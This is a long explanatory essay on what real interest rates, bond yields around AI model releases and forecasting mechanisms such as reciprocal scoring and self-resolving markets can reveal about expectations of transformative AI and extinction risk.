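Impatience is the extra return people want for waiting, even if nothing else changes. Growth means growth in consumption per person. Risk aversion, γ (gamma), sets how quickly an extra dollar loses value as people get richer. If γ is 1, doubling someone's consumption halves the value of an extra dollar to them. If γ is 2, it cuts the value to a quarter. The last term is negative because people unsure of their future income save more in case it turns out badly.

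The table sets impatience at 1% and leaves out uncertainty. Its second row spreads Ana's 15% chance of extinction by 2035 evenly over nine years.

| What people expect | Real rate if γ is 1 | Real rate if γ is 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 2% growth, no risk of extinction | 3% | 5% |
| 2% growth, 1.8% yearly chance of extinction | 4.8% | 6.8% |
| 30% growth, no risk of extinction | 31% | 61% |

The 30% comes from a January 2023 forum post by Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, who used it to represent the growth that AI might cause if it goes well. Real rates in their historical data never rose above 5%.

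Ordinary uncertainty about growth hardly matters. If growth typically differs from its average by 2 percentage points, the last term is 0.02 percentage points when γ is 1. But the equation treats each year's growth as independent of the last, and the arrival of AGI could change growth for decades. It is then safer to calculate a bond's price directly, by averaging the value of a dollar over the possible futures.

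Suppose everyone shares Ana's beliefs, γ is 1, and consumption grows by 2% a year in ordinary futures and 30% in abundance.

| Future | Number out of 100 | Value today of a dollar in nine years |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary life, with or without AGI | 75 | 77 cents |
| Abundance | 10 | 9 cents |
| Extinction | 15 | Nothing |

The average is about 58 cents, so a bond that pays a dollar in nine years earns about 6.2% a year, compared with 3% if everyone expected ordinary life. Using Ana's average growth in the equation and ignoring uncertainty would give about 8%. That is too high because a dollar is worth more in slow-growth futures, so they have more influence on the price.

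### The evidence from growth forecasts

The US government sells bonds whose payments rise with consumer prices. Their yield, the yearly return to someone who buys now and holds the bond until it matures, is a fairly direct measure of the real interest rate. When Chow and colleagues wrote their post, the 10-year and 30-year real yields were both 1.6%. Britain had sold a 50-year bond with a real yield of −2.4% in 2021. They concluded that either transformative AI was probably more than 30 years away or investors were badly wrong, and that markets were "decisively rejecting" its arrival within ten years.

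The 10-year yield was still only about 1.9% in April 2026, according to the asset manager State Street, up from about −1.1% in mid-2021. In a podcast recorded in March 2026, Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), Halperin, who co-wrote the post, discussed why Silicon Valley's expectations of growth weren't yet showing up in interest rates.

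The argument needs evidence that expected growth raises interest rates. In the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada, higher real yields have tended to come before faster growth. A line fitted to the ten-year data predicts growth of 2.6% a year when the yield is 1.6%, and about 2.9% when it is 1.9%. These forecasts are crude, as Chow and colleagues acknowledge, because the ten-year periods overlap and the four economies tend to rise and fall together.

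*Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (2023) runs a stronger test using surveys of professional forecasters in 89 countries. For countries without inflation-protected bonds, it estimates the real interest rate by subtracting the forecasters' expected inflation from the ordinary bond yield. It also subtracts an allowance for default, because a government that might not repay has to offer a high rate whatever its country's growth prospects. Real rates were higher where forecasters expected faster growth, and rose when growth forecasts rose. The paper found the same relationship using bursts of valuable patents, which change expected growth for reasons mostly unrelated to interest rates.

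Several earlier studies had found a weak or negative relationship. Chow and colleagues blame the way those studies measured expected inflation, which was usually to project past inflation forwards. In September 2023, for example, prices had risen 3.7% over the past year, but forecasters expected only 2.7% over the next. A later version of their paper, *Transformative AI, existential risk, and real interest rates* (2025), still claims that higher growth expectations cause higher long-term real rates. According to Andrews and Farboodi, the June 2026 version reports that medium-term real rates rise with both expected growth and later actual growth.

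All of this evidence comes from growth differences of a few percentage points. It supports the direction of the effect, but lasting growth of 30% a year is far outside that range, so the predicted rate of 31% is extrapolated from theory.

There is much less evidence on extinction. Chow and colleagues found essentially no studies of how extinction risk affects interest rates, so they looked at people who learned about their own life expectancy. When a new AIDS treatment in Malawi allowed people to live longer, they saved more and spent more on education. People who learned early that they carried the gene for Huntington's disease, which shortens life, were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. These studies show that some people plan for the length of their lives. Extinction could have a larger effect than an individual's death because it would also remove the reason to save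 for one's children. But it is much more abstract than a medical diagnosis, so people might respond to it less.

### Whether anyone would correct a rate that is too low

Suppose Ana is sure that other investors underestimate AI. She could borrow a 30-year inflation-protected bond, sell it, and buy it back for less if interest rates rise, since higher rates lower bond prices. Chow and colleagues estimated that if the market was wrong, investors could easily make $1 trillion from US government bonds alone. But Ana couldn't spend her profit if AI killed everyone, and she might not need it if AI made everyone rich.

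She can still profit if other investors become alarmed while money still matters, but not if the catastrophe comes without warning. At a yield of 2%, a bond that pays a dollar in 30 years costs 55 cents. If she sells one and earns 1% a year above inflation on the cash, she has 58 cents after five years. Buying the bond back costs 61 cents if its yield is still 2%, so she loses 3 cents. If the yield has risen to 5%, the bond costs about 30 cents and she gains 28 cents. She breaks even on average if the chance of such a rise is roughly 10%. Her trade is therefore a bet on what investors will believe in five years, much like the Manifold question that cancels before its date.

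Rates could rise even if nobody made this trade, because anyone who expects catastrophe benefits from spending more now. But each person affects the rate only in proportion to her wealth. Suppose people who own 5% of all wealth think extinction has a 10% chance of happening each year, and everyone else thinks it impossible. The rate rises by only about half a percentage point (5% of 10), even if the worried minority knows far more about AI. People who are right in an ordinary market grow richer and gain influence over prices, but here the worried people spend their savings, so each year that humanity survives leaves them with a smaller share of the wealth and less influence over the rate.

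People may also plan only for the futures they survive. A card player who can win only if the last card is an ace plays as though it will be one, because otherwise she loses whatever she does. Someone who reasoned the same way about extinction would save for retirement as if extinction could not happen. If everyone did so, the chance of extinction would drop out of the equation.

The comparison with cards is imperfect, because a holiday taken this year is enjoyable even if the world ends later. A person who ignores this isn't making the best use of her money by her own standards. The evidence on whether people actually ignore it is mixed. The Malawi and Huntington's studies found large responses to life expectancy, whereas the essay on betting on doom discussed earlier reports that people with a fatal diagnosis barely change their non-medical spending. If people who own half of all wealth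 plan only for futures in which humanity survives, the interest rate would reflect only about half of the average fear of extinction.

Other objections concern growth. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) argues that economic growth makes an extra dollar less valuable to people when it gives them more of what they already buy, but may not when it brings new products. Someone who expects to be able to buy an extra century of healthy life in 2040 has a good reason to save. People who care mainly about having more than their neighbours also have no reason to save less if everyone gets rich together. Chow and colleagues accept both exceptions. In either case, good AI could arrive without raising rates, though the danger of extinction would still raise them.

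### Why share prices are harder to read

It may seem more natural to look at the share prices of AI companies. A share's price depends on its expected dividends and on the interest rate that investors use to value them. Faster growth raises the dividends, but it also raises the interest rate, which makes any given future dividend worth less today. If dividends grow at the same rate as consumption and nothing is uncertain, then

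share price / yearly dividend = 1 / (real rate − growth)

The next table starts from an impatience of 4% and shows how many times the yearly dividend a share would cost.

| γ | 1% growth | 2% growth | 2% growth and a 1% yearly chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 28.6 | 33.3 | 25 |
| 1 | 25 | 25 | 20 |
| 2 | 20 | 16.7 | 14.3 |

Faster growth raises share prices if γ is below 1, lowers them if γ is above 1, and leaves them unchanged if γ is exactly 1. Economists disagree about which value of γ is right. The danger of extinction lowers share prices in every row, so it can cancel the effect of faster growth when γ is below 1. With γ at 0.5, suppose expected growth rises from 1% to 3% while the yearly chance of extinction rises from zero to 1%. Shares would cost 28.6 times their dividends both before and after. The real interest rate would rise from 4.5% to 6.5%, because both changes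 raise it.

The price of a single company also depends on its share of the profits. Nvidia's shares could soar because investors expect it to outsell other chip makers during a modest boom. They could also rise because workers buy them as insurance against losing their jobs to AI, even if those workers expect the economy to suffer. A high price for an AI company is weak evidence about the risk of extinction, since its shares would be worthless after an extinction.

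### Yields around 30 model releases

The level of interest rates depends on many things besides AI, including ageing populations, government debt and central banks. Andrews and Farboodi therefore looked at how yields changed around the release dates of important AI models. Their July 2026 paper covers 30 release dates from November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, to December 2025. The models came from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI.

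Yields on US government bonds fell by an average of more than ten basis points (0.1 percentage points) for some maturities, and the decline lasted for about six weeks after the release. Most of the decline began 10 to 15 trading days before the release, perhaps because some outsiders already had access. The research group METR, for example, received a version of GPT-4.5 a week before the public did.

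Any set of 30 dates might coincide with falling yields by luck, so Andrews and Farboodi made two comparisons. First, they drew 5,000 sets of random dates, matching the number of releases in each year, and checked how often yields changed as much as they did around the real releases. Second, they kept the release dates but shifted the record of yields by up to 199 trading days in either direction. This preserves the spacing between releases, in case one company's release prompts another's.

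They also sorted the releases by whether the median Metaculus forecast for AGI moved earlier (17 releases) or later (13) around each release. The table shows p-values, adjusted for testing many bonds at once. A p-value is the chance of seeing changes at least this large if the releases had no effect.

| Comparison | Trading days before and after | All releases | Forecast moved earlier | Forecast moved later |
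|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random dates | 15 | 0.039 | 0.007 | 0.976 |
| Random dates | 30 | 0.132 | 0.040 | 0.744 |
| Shifted yields | 15 | 0.080 | 0.030 | 1.000 |
| Shifted yields | 30 | 0.150 | 0.120 | 1.000 |

The evidence is strongest for the releases that made forecasters expect AGI sooner. A strict correction for testing two window lengths doubles the smaller p-value in each comparison. In the comparison with random dates, this gives 0.078 for all releases and 0.014 for those that moved the forecast earlier. A third test found that yields fell more when the forecast moved earlier by a larger amount. The evidence for this relationship was strong over 15 days (p = 0.003) but not over 30 (p = 0.441).

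Other events may have moved yields at the same time. For example, OpenAI released GPT-4 four days after Silicon Valley Bank collapsed, and a banking crisis can lower yields by itself. Leaving out any one release made little difference. When two or three were left out, yields still fell around the encouraging releases, though with some combinations the fall was no longer statistically significant. The pattern for long-term bonds also held after controlling for economic surprises, stock-market volatility and the tone of the news. Corporate bond yields fell similarly around the encouraging releases. The S&P 500 and Nvidia's shares showed no lasting response, which is consistent with share prices being hard to interpret.

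### What the fall would mean in the simplest model

To infer investors' beliefs from the fall, Andrews and Farboodi looked at rates for lending that starts ten years from now. More uncertainty about long-run growth would lower these rates most for the most distant years, because errors in a growth forecast compound over time. They found that rates for all the later years fell by about 0.098 percentage points per release, with no clear sign of a larger fall for the most distant years.

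That leaves expected growth and the chance of an extreme outcome as the terms in the equation that could explain the fall. If γ is 2 and the whole fall came from lower expected growth, investors cut their forecast of annual growth by 0.049 points, since 2 × 0.049 is 0.098. If it all came from a lower chance of an extreme outcome, that annual chance fell by 0.098 points. An extreme outcome means extinction or an abundance in which it no longer matters what anyone owns, so a lower chance of one could mean that investors became less afraid of AI or less hopeful about it. The price-ratio evidence described earlier suggests that a lower chance of an extreme outcome can't be the whole explanation.

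Adding up all 30 releases gives a fall of about 2.9 percentage points in the yearly chance of an extreme outcome. The chance must therefore have started at 2.9% or more, which amounts to about 26% over ten years. A chance that high would by itself have justified a real yield above the 1.6% on 10-year and 30-year bonds at the end of 2022, before adding anything for impatience or growth. So either the effects of the releases don't simply add up, or the model is missing something important. Andrews and Farboodi acknowledge that the numbers may seem surprisingly large and that the model's assumptions are implausible, and they consider other explanations.

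A narrower measurement gives a much smaller effect. Christensen and Rudebusch (2026), in *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r\*?*, used nearly the same releases up to September 2025, after correcting the date of one Google model. They estimated the natural real rate, the short-term rate that investors expect once temporary disturbances have passed. Across three-day windows around 26 release dates, each of their four estimates fell by a total of 0.23 to 0.35 percentage points, or about 0.01 points per release. Three-day windows miss most of the period before a release, when Andrews and Farboodi saw yields start to fall, but they leave less time for unrelated news to affect the result.

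The natural rate rose by about one percentage point over the 2020s, but mostly on days without news about AI models, so that news doesn't seem to explain the rise. Christensen and Rudebusch couldn't explain most of it with news about government budgets or central banks either. The rise in real rates since 2021 therefore doesn't by itself show that investors were starting to expect transformative AI.

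### Why good news about AI might lower yields

People have drawn opposite conclusions from the same findings. Andrews and Farboodi asked whether markets believe in transformative AI in an earlier version of their paper, which covered AI releases in 2023 and 2024. The blog Marginal Revolution answered "No", because falling yields implied that investors expected less growth or less danger. Andrews and Farboodi now conclude that investors do take the possibility seriously, because AI releases move the prices of bonds that have no direct connection to AI. Which conclusion is right depends on why yields fell.

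In Maresca's 2026 model, AI lowers interest rates by moving wealth towards households that own shares and other risky assets. The households that keep their savings in bonds set the price of safe bonds, and they may lose wages and become poorer even as the economy grows. In the main results, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), growth rises from 2% to 11% a year, yet the safe interest rate falls to almost zero. The extra return on shares over safe bonds rises from 6% to over 20%.

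A simple example shows how this can happen. Suppose impatience is 2%, γ is 1, and the economy grows by 11% a year. If everyone shares equally in the growth, the real rate is 13%. If bondholders instead expect their own consumption to shrink by 1% a year, they will lend at 1%. Shareholders who expect to be rich would like to borrow at that rate, and the rate stays low only if something limits how much they can borrow. Chow and colleagues had considered inequality in their forum post and replied that the wealthy would dominate the market, so their reluctance to save would still raise rates. The dispute is therefore about whether the people who expect to gain from AI would borrow enough to push up the price of credit. (Maresca's 2025 model of a race for wealth had produced higher rates instead.)

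Andrews and Farboodi discuss two further explanations. The economist Ricardo Caballero argues that AI enriches people who already save much of their income, and that their extra savings lower interest rates. Howard Kung and colleagues argue that faster growth would raise tax revenue and make US government debt safer, so lenders would accept a lower yield. But the price of insurance against a US government default did not respond strongly to the releases, which is some evidence against Kung and colleagues' explanation.

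| Explanation for falling yields | Expected growth | Chance of an extreme outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Investors became less optimistic about AI's effect on the economy | Falls | No change needed |
| Investors came to see extinction or boundless abundance as less likely | No change needed | Falls |
| AI enriches shareholders but not bondholders | Can rise | No change needed |
| AI enriches people who save a lot | Can rise | No change needed |
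| Government debt becomes safer | Rises | No change needed |

None of these explains why yields fell after encouraging releases but didn't rise after disappointing ones. Andrews and Farboodi suggest that the disappointing releases weren't bad news. The probability on a second Metaculus question, about whether human-level AI would exist before 2040, rose by an average of 0.5 percentage points around the disappointing releases, compared with 1.3 points around the encouraging ones.

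All four companies in the main sample keep their most important models closed, so customers can use them only through the company. Daniel Björkegren's 2026 paper, which Andrews and Farboodi discuss, also included open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. Long-term yields fell around the closed releases, as in the main sample, but rose around the open ones. This may be because investors expect closed models to enrich a few companies and open ones to spread the gains more widely, which would fit Maresca's mechanism.

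Björkegren's result weakens any claim that AI progress in general lowers interest rates, because the two effects could partly cancel. But the contrast might also depend on which models were chosen. Andrews and Farboodi still found that yields fell around the encouraging releases when they added 14 releases by Meta and DeepSeek, whose main models were open, though the result was less statistically significant.

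### What a yield can rule out

We can't infer all the beliefs in the equation from a single yield. Each row below gives a real rate of 1.9% when γ is 1. The fourth column is the amount by which uncertainty and demand for safe bonds lower the rate.

| Impatience | Yearly chance of extinction | Expected growth | Reduction | Real rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0% | 1.5% | 0.6 points | 1.9% |
| 1% | 1% | 1.5% | 1.6 points | 1.9% |
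| 1% | 0% | 4% | 3.1 points | 1.9% |

The first row describes investors who expect nothing unusual. The second describes investors who put the chance of extinction within ten years at almost 10%. Nobody can measure the fourth column accurately enough to tell the two groups apart.

Very strong beliefs are easier to rule out. If investors on average gave extinction a 20% chance each year and saved accordingly, something would have to lower the rate by about 20 percentage points to keep it near 1.9%. A belief in explosive growth is harder to rule out, because in Maresca's model a very unequal boom keeps rates near zero. Inequality wouldn't keep rates low in this way if investors feared extinction, since everyone would die. So a low yield is better evidence that few wealthy people are acting on a fear of imminent extinction than that few expect a boom.

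It is weak evidence about the danger itself, because investors who wrongly ignore extinction lose nothing by it while they are alive.

A fall in yields after a model release is even harder to interpret. It can mean that investors have become less afraid of AI, less hopeful about it, or more confident that it will make other people rich. Researchers could narrow down the explanations by surveying a panel of bond investors before and after each release, asking how fast they expect their own consumption to grow and how likely they think extinction is.

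## Scoring forecasts without waiting for the outcome

A forecasting site that awards points instead of money avoids part of the problem with market prices, because forecasters don't have to guess what a dollar will buy after AGI. But the site can award points for an extinction forecast only if people survive to receive them, so a forecast of 0% always gets the best score. Researchers have designed scores that a site can award before the outcome is known, mostly by comparing each forecast with those of other well-informed people. However, forecasters can also earn these scores by making the same mistakes as the people they are compared with.

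### Why a forecast of zero always wins

A scoring rule assigns points to a forecast based on the outcome. The rule is proper if a forecaster maximizes her expected score by reporting her true belief, and strictly proper if any other report lowers her expected score. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski et al., 2021) traces these rules to meteorologists in the 1950s, who wanted honest forecasts and a way to compare forecasters.

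The Brier score is the best-known example. In its usual form, it is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Mandal, Radanović and Parkes (2020), in *The Effectiveness of Peer Prediction in Long-Term Forecasting*, used a version in which higher scores are better. For a forecast f, it gives 1 − (1 − f)² points if the event happens and 1 − f² if it doesn't. A forecaster who believes the event has probability p therefore expects

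p × (1 − (1 − f)²) + (1 − p) × (1 − f²) = 1 − p(1 − p) − (f − p)²

Only the last term depends on her report, and it costs her nothing when f equals p.

Suppose Elena gives extinction by 2100 a 30% chance and is deciding what to report.

| Report | Score if people survive | Score if they don't | Elena's expected score if both counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 0 | 0.70 |
| 5% | 0.9975 | 0.0975 | 0.7275 |
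| 30% | 0.91 | 0.51 | 0.79 |

If both outcomes counted, Elena would do best to report 30%. But nobody will ever award the points in the third column, so only the second column counts. There, 0% gets the best score whatever she believes and however great the danger really was. The penalty grows with the square of the forecast, so an honest 30% is penalized 36 times as heavily as an honest 5%.

This also distorts forecasters' track records, as it does those of traders who bet on rare disasters. If forecasters on a site estimate the chance every January that humanity will die out that year, one who always says 0% will have a perfect record for as long as people survive, and one who correctly says 5% will always score worse.

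The problem also affects questions on other subjects. If nobody awards points after extinction, forecasters maximize their expected score by reporting the probability of the event given that people survive. Ana believes there is a 50% chance of AGI by 2035, but she would do best to report 41%.

### Reciprocal scoring

Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, proposed to score forecasters against one another. The procedure has four steps:

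1. Recruit forecasters with strong records on questions that have already settled.
2. Divide them into two groups that can't communicate with each other.
3. Ask both groups the same question, and let the members of each group share evidence among themselves.
4. Pay each forecaster more the closer her answer is to the other group's median.

For example, an organiser might pay each forecaster $100 minus $1,000 times the squared distance between their report and the other group's median. If that median for extinction is 6%, a report of 0% earns $96.40, a report of 5% earns $99.90, and a report of 30% earns $42.40. A report of 0% no longer automatically earns the most, and the organiser can pay the forecasters the same week.

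A forecaster doesn't know the other group's median in advance, so her best report is the average of the values she thinks it might take. She should report her honest estimate if she expects the other group to seek the truth too. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* describes the most accurate answer as a Schelling point, an answer that people choose because they expect others to choose it.

Other answers can also be stable. In an example from Karger and colleagues, Anna, Bob and Charlie forecast how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, and win a prize only if all three give the same number. They could say zero without any work, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling. Once all three settle on one of these numbers, none of them gains by changing their answer alone. The first two answers stop being stable if Bob and Charlie know that one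 participant always works hard, if the prize is worth the effort, and if everyone expects hard work to lead to the same number. The last condition is doubtful for extinction by AI, because people who have studied it for years still disagree widely.

A forecaster who thinks the other group is biased has a reason to misreport. Suppose she cares about being right with weight α and about the prize with weight π, and that both kinds of loss grow with squared distance. Her best report is then

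report = (α × her own belief + π × the forecast she expects from others) / (α + π)

If a forecaster believes the risk is 20%, expects the others to say 4%, and gives the prize three times as much weight as the truth, she reports 8%. If she cares only about the prize, she reports 4%. Karger and colleagues reply that it is unwise to assume bias in people with excellent records. But an AI researcher could respect those people's record on elections and still think they underestimate AI.

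Private information is less of a problem in large groups. Suppose a forecaster has read an untranslated article, and each of the 50 people in the other group has an independent 10% chance of finding it. The chance that all of them miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%, so she should use what she learned. A large group doesn't help with an argument that the others have already read and rejected.

### Testing it on questions with answers

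Karger and colleagues first tested the method on ten questions that would settle within a month, including COVID-19 cases, oil prices and the temperature in New York. In June 2021, they randomly assigned 1,284 people to three groups. One group competed for prizes based on Brier scores, and another for prizes based on how close their forecasts were to those of a panel of superforecasters. The third, a control group, received prizes by random draw.

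The median standardised error (lower is better) was −0.53 with Brier scores, −0.52 with reciprocal scoring and −0.34 in the control group. The first two did not differ significantly (p = 0.40), and reciprocal scoring clearly beat the control (p = 0.001). On a second measure, which also counted how well people described their uncertainty, Brier scores did slightly better than reciprocal scoring (p = 0.03). The experiment shows that people try to be accurate when they are scored against a panel they trust, but it can't show whether the panel would be a good target on a kind of question that has never been resolved.

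In the summer of 2020, two teams of about a dozen skilled forecasters used the method on American COVID-19 policies. They estimated total deaths with no change in policy, and again with each of 13 measures imposed immediately. Because the organisers didn't need an outcome, they could ask what a policy would cause, which avoids the problem with conditional markets described earlier. Organisers could ask about an immediate pause in AI development in the same way.

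The teams ranked the policies in nearly the same order without communicating (a rank correlation of 0.83, where 1 would mean identical rankings). However, they underestimated pandemic deaths in 2021, with a combined median of 110,212, when almost 317,000 Americans had died by the end of that September. In an anonymous survey afterwards, 7 of 19 participants said they had sometimes reported something other than their exact belief, though by only about 15% on average.

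In October 2018, Mandal and colleagues compared outcome scores with a different kind of peer score among 891 online workers who forecast 18 events over a week. Of the two, only the peer score is available on an extinction question. A worker gained points for agreeing with a peer on the same question and lost points for agreeing across two different questions, so someone who answered 50% to everything gained nothing. Daily payments based on these points brought workers back more often and led them to revise their forecasts more. But the forecasts were generally most accurate in the two groups whose pay depended only on the outcome, one of which also received a daily peer ranking. A group paid partly by outcome and partly by peer score was not among the most accurate.

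*The Forecasting Proficiency Test*, a post in the newsletter Telling the Future, says that predicting other people's forecasts is almost as good a test of skill as predicting events. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022) proposes that forecasters also predict which questions others will find informative and which measures others will think most likely to reduce a risk.

### Markets that settle themselves

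Reciprocal scoring keeps the two groups apart, so neither learns from the other until the end. Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, designed a market in which each forecaster sees every earlier forecast. It works as follows:

1. Forecasters arrive one at a time, and each gives a probability.
2. After every forecast, the market ends with a small probability α.
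3. The last forecast, r, takes the place of the outcome. The organiser pays earlier forecasters according to how much each of them improved the previous forecast, as judged by r.
4. The last k forecasters receive a flat fee instead.

The payment in step 3 is

r × ln(new / old) + (1 − r) × ln((1 − new) / (1 − old))

where "old" is the forecast a person found and "new" is the one she left. Suppose she finds a forecast of 10%, the market ends at 25%, and the organiser pays $100 for each point.

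| Her forecast | Payment |
|---|---|
| 1% | −$50 |
| 10% | $0 |
| 20% | $8 |
| 25% | $9 |
| 50% | −$4 |

A forecast of exactly 0% would lose without limit, so the organiser has to forbid it.

A forecaster doesn't know r when she makes her report. If she reports honestly and later forecasters believe her, they will add their own evidence to hers. She expects that evidence, on average, to push r neither above nor below her own belief, so reporting that belief earns her the most on average.

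The flat fee is necessary because a forecaster near the end could gain by exaggerating. Two people who are both nearly certain get a better score than two who agree on something close to 50%, so she might try to push the last forecaster towards certainty. Evidence from people in between weakens her influence. Srinivasan and colleagues prove that the gap between her true belief and the final forecast she expects is at most

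¼ × ((1 − η)/η − η/(1 − η)) × (1 − δ)ᵏ

Here η is the lowest probability of any piece of evidence a forecaster might receive, and δ measures how well the evidence distinguishes the two outcomes. If each forecaster has an independent hint that is right 70% of the time, 45 later forecasters are enough to guarantee that the gap stays below one percentage point. With hints that are right 60% of the time, the same guarantee takes 149 later forecasters.

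If k is 45, an organiser who wants to score 100 people on average sets α to 1/145, or about 0.7%. Each forecaster then has a 27% chance of receiving the flat fee.

The proof also assumes that forecasters start from the same prior beliefs, reason perfectly, don't mind risk, and have evidence that is independent once the true answer is fixed. Ordinary markets need the same independence for a comparable guarantee. People who forecast extinction by AI have mostly read the same papers, so their evidence is unlikely to be independent, and none of them can show that a hint about extinction is right 60% of the time. If they all repeat the previous forecast, nobody improves on it and the scored payments are zero. Honest forecasting pays more, but only for people who believe the others will be honest too.

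*Carroll Mechanisms* (2026) notes that the last trader has a lot of power. Because trading ends at a random time, it is hard to arrange to be last, but someone trading under many names would have a better chance. Without verified identities, the last 45 trades might also come from far fewer than 45 people, in which case the guarantee would fail.

The experiments so far have tested simpler designs. Ahlstrom-Vij found in *Self-resolving Information Markets* that markets settled internally, without using the true answer, were practically as accurate on average as ordinary ones. The 2024 review *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* explains that the participants were estimating a share of black balls. It suggests that they may not have understood how the two markets differed, in which case that misunderstanding led them to trade honestly. The review also describes a 2012 experiment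 by Slamka and colleagues, in which internally settled markets did slightly worse than an ordinary one. Srinivasan and colleagues say the most important next step is to test their own payment rule.

*Collective intelligence in science* (2026) proposes a variant with play money, in which a random draw decides the result. If the final price is 30 cents, YES has a 30% chance of winning, and the winners receive real rewards. The paper argues that participants would share their evidence in a chat and trade as if the true answer would decide the result, but it describes part of the reasoning behind this as not fully formalised.

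### Asking experts in 2100

A panel could also judge the risk later, when more evidence is available. In Manifold's *If humanity survives this century, what beta will we retroactively assign*, traders predict how experts in 2100 will rate humanity's chances of surviving from 2024 until then. The experts will state a beta distribution, which is a curve over possible probabilities. Its two parameters, alpha and beta, work roughly like counts of successes and failures, and the average probability is alpha / (alpha + beta).

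Unlike traders today, the experts will know that humanity survived, so the question subtracts one from their alpha, as if removing one success. If they state an alpha of 3 and a beta of 2, their average is 3/5, or 60%, and the corrected average is 2/4, or 50%.

The correction is too small if the experts have also learned why people survived. Suppose alignment is equally likely to be easy, with a 90% chance of survival, or hard, with a 10% chance, so the overall chance today is 50%. Alignment was easy in 90% of the futures with survivors, and experts who know it was easy will confidently answer 90%. In the other 10%, they will answer 10%. A trader who wants to match the panel should therefore predict 82%, the average of their answers, although she believes the chance of survival is 50%. Subtracting one from alpha hardly changes this, because an expert who is sure of 90% might state an alpha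 of 900 and a beta of 100.

Traders also collect nothing unless they, or people they care about, are alive in 2100. So the proposal rewards detailed opinions about the risk only in futures where the danger has passed.

### The 2022 tournament

Researchers can collect expert opinions more carefully instead of inventing a payment. In *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood*, Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020) reviewed 67 published estimates of threats such as asteroids, pandemics and nuclear war. Two groups of researchers had used the same simple model for the same pandemic risk, and their answers differed by a factor of more than ten million. Beard, Rowe and Fox recommended wider use of structured methods, in which experts answer the same questions and revise their answers over several rounds.

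The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament did this on a large scale. From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute took 169 experts and superforecasters through four stages of forecasting and discussion. The institute rewarded both accurate forecasts and written explanations that made other people's forecasts more accurate.

According to the Longterm Wiki, a reference site, the experts' final forecast was a 3% chance of extinction by AI before 2100, and the superforecasters' was 0.38%. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that four months of discussion barely changed either group's forecasts. The people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years, and they overestimated how worried everyone else was. Reciprocal scoring would have lowered their scores for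 that overestimate, but it would not have shown whether they were wrong about AI.

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had settled. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability each group had assigned to the actual outcome of each of four AI questions.

| AI result | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a mathematics test | 21.4% | 9.3% |
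| Score on MMLU, an academic test | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY, a reading test | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, superforecasters more than experts. If the four results were independent, multiplying their ratios would favour the experts by about 65 to 1. But they mostly reflect the same surprise, that language models improved faster than expected, and counting them as a single result lowers the ratio to about 2.5 to 1. Like FrontierMath, the four results don't measure whether people can control AI.

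When all the questions were counted, the experts' advantage disappeared, and they were about as accurate as the superforecasters. Both groups overestimated progress in climate technology, the experts by more. For carbon dioxide captured from the air in 2024, the superforecasters' median forecast was 0.32 million tonnes and the experts' was 0.60 million, but the true figure was 0.01 million. Individual forecasters in both groups were less accurate than a simple rule that extended current trends.

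Participants' short-term accuracy was also nearly uncorrelated with their estimates of various risks by 2100, and none of the correlations was statistically significant. With 38 questions, many of them on related subjects, a weak relationship could easily have gone unnoticed. Still, this is the most direct evidence so far, and it gives no reason to trust either side's extinction forecast because of that side's short-term record.

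More questions will resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will say by then that AGI exists, which superforecasters gave a 1% chance and experts 9%. The answers will show whether people who are accurate over five to eight years hold different views about extinction from those who are accurate over two or three.

### When everyone makes the same mistake

The organiser's choice of panel can largely determine the answer. Two groups of superforecasters like those in the tournament would probably settle near 0.4% for extinction by AI, and two groups of experts like the tournament's would probably settle near 3%. Members of either panel would predict one another well and earn excellent scores, even though at least one panel must be far off.

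A dissenter loses money for disagreeing, even if she is right. With the payment used earlier, an expert who says 3% when the other group's median is 0.38% loses 69 cents out of $100. She can afford that, so experts may still report small disagreements. But if she believes the risk is 30%, saying so costs her about $88. The 69-cent penalty also gives her little reason to spend weeks working out whether the risk is 3% or 0.3%.

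Larger panels don't correct a shared error. Suppose each forecaster is typically wrong by 10 percentage points. If their errors are independent, the average of 100 forecasts is typically wrong by 1 point. If any two forecasters' errors have a correlation of 0.5, the typical error is

10 × √(0.5 + 0.5/100) ≈ 7.1 points

and no number of extra forecasters would bring it below 7.07. The last trader in a self-resolving market has the same problem, since she has seen more forecasts than anyone else but may have learned the same mistake from all of them.

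An organiser can at least show the disagreement. Karger and colleagues discuss a method in which forecasters predict how each of several known schools of thought would answer. Other researchers have applied it to forecasts about China. For AI, forecasters might predict the median answer of superforecasters, of researchers who build AI and of researchers who study its dangers. Readers would see three numbers instead of a single consensus, and would have to judge the arguments for each.
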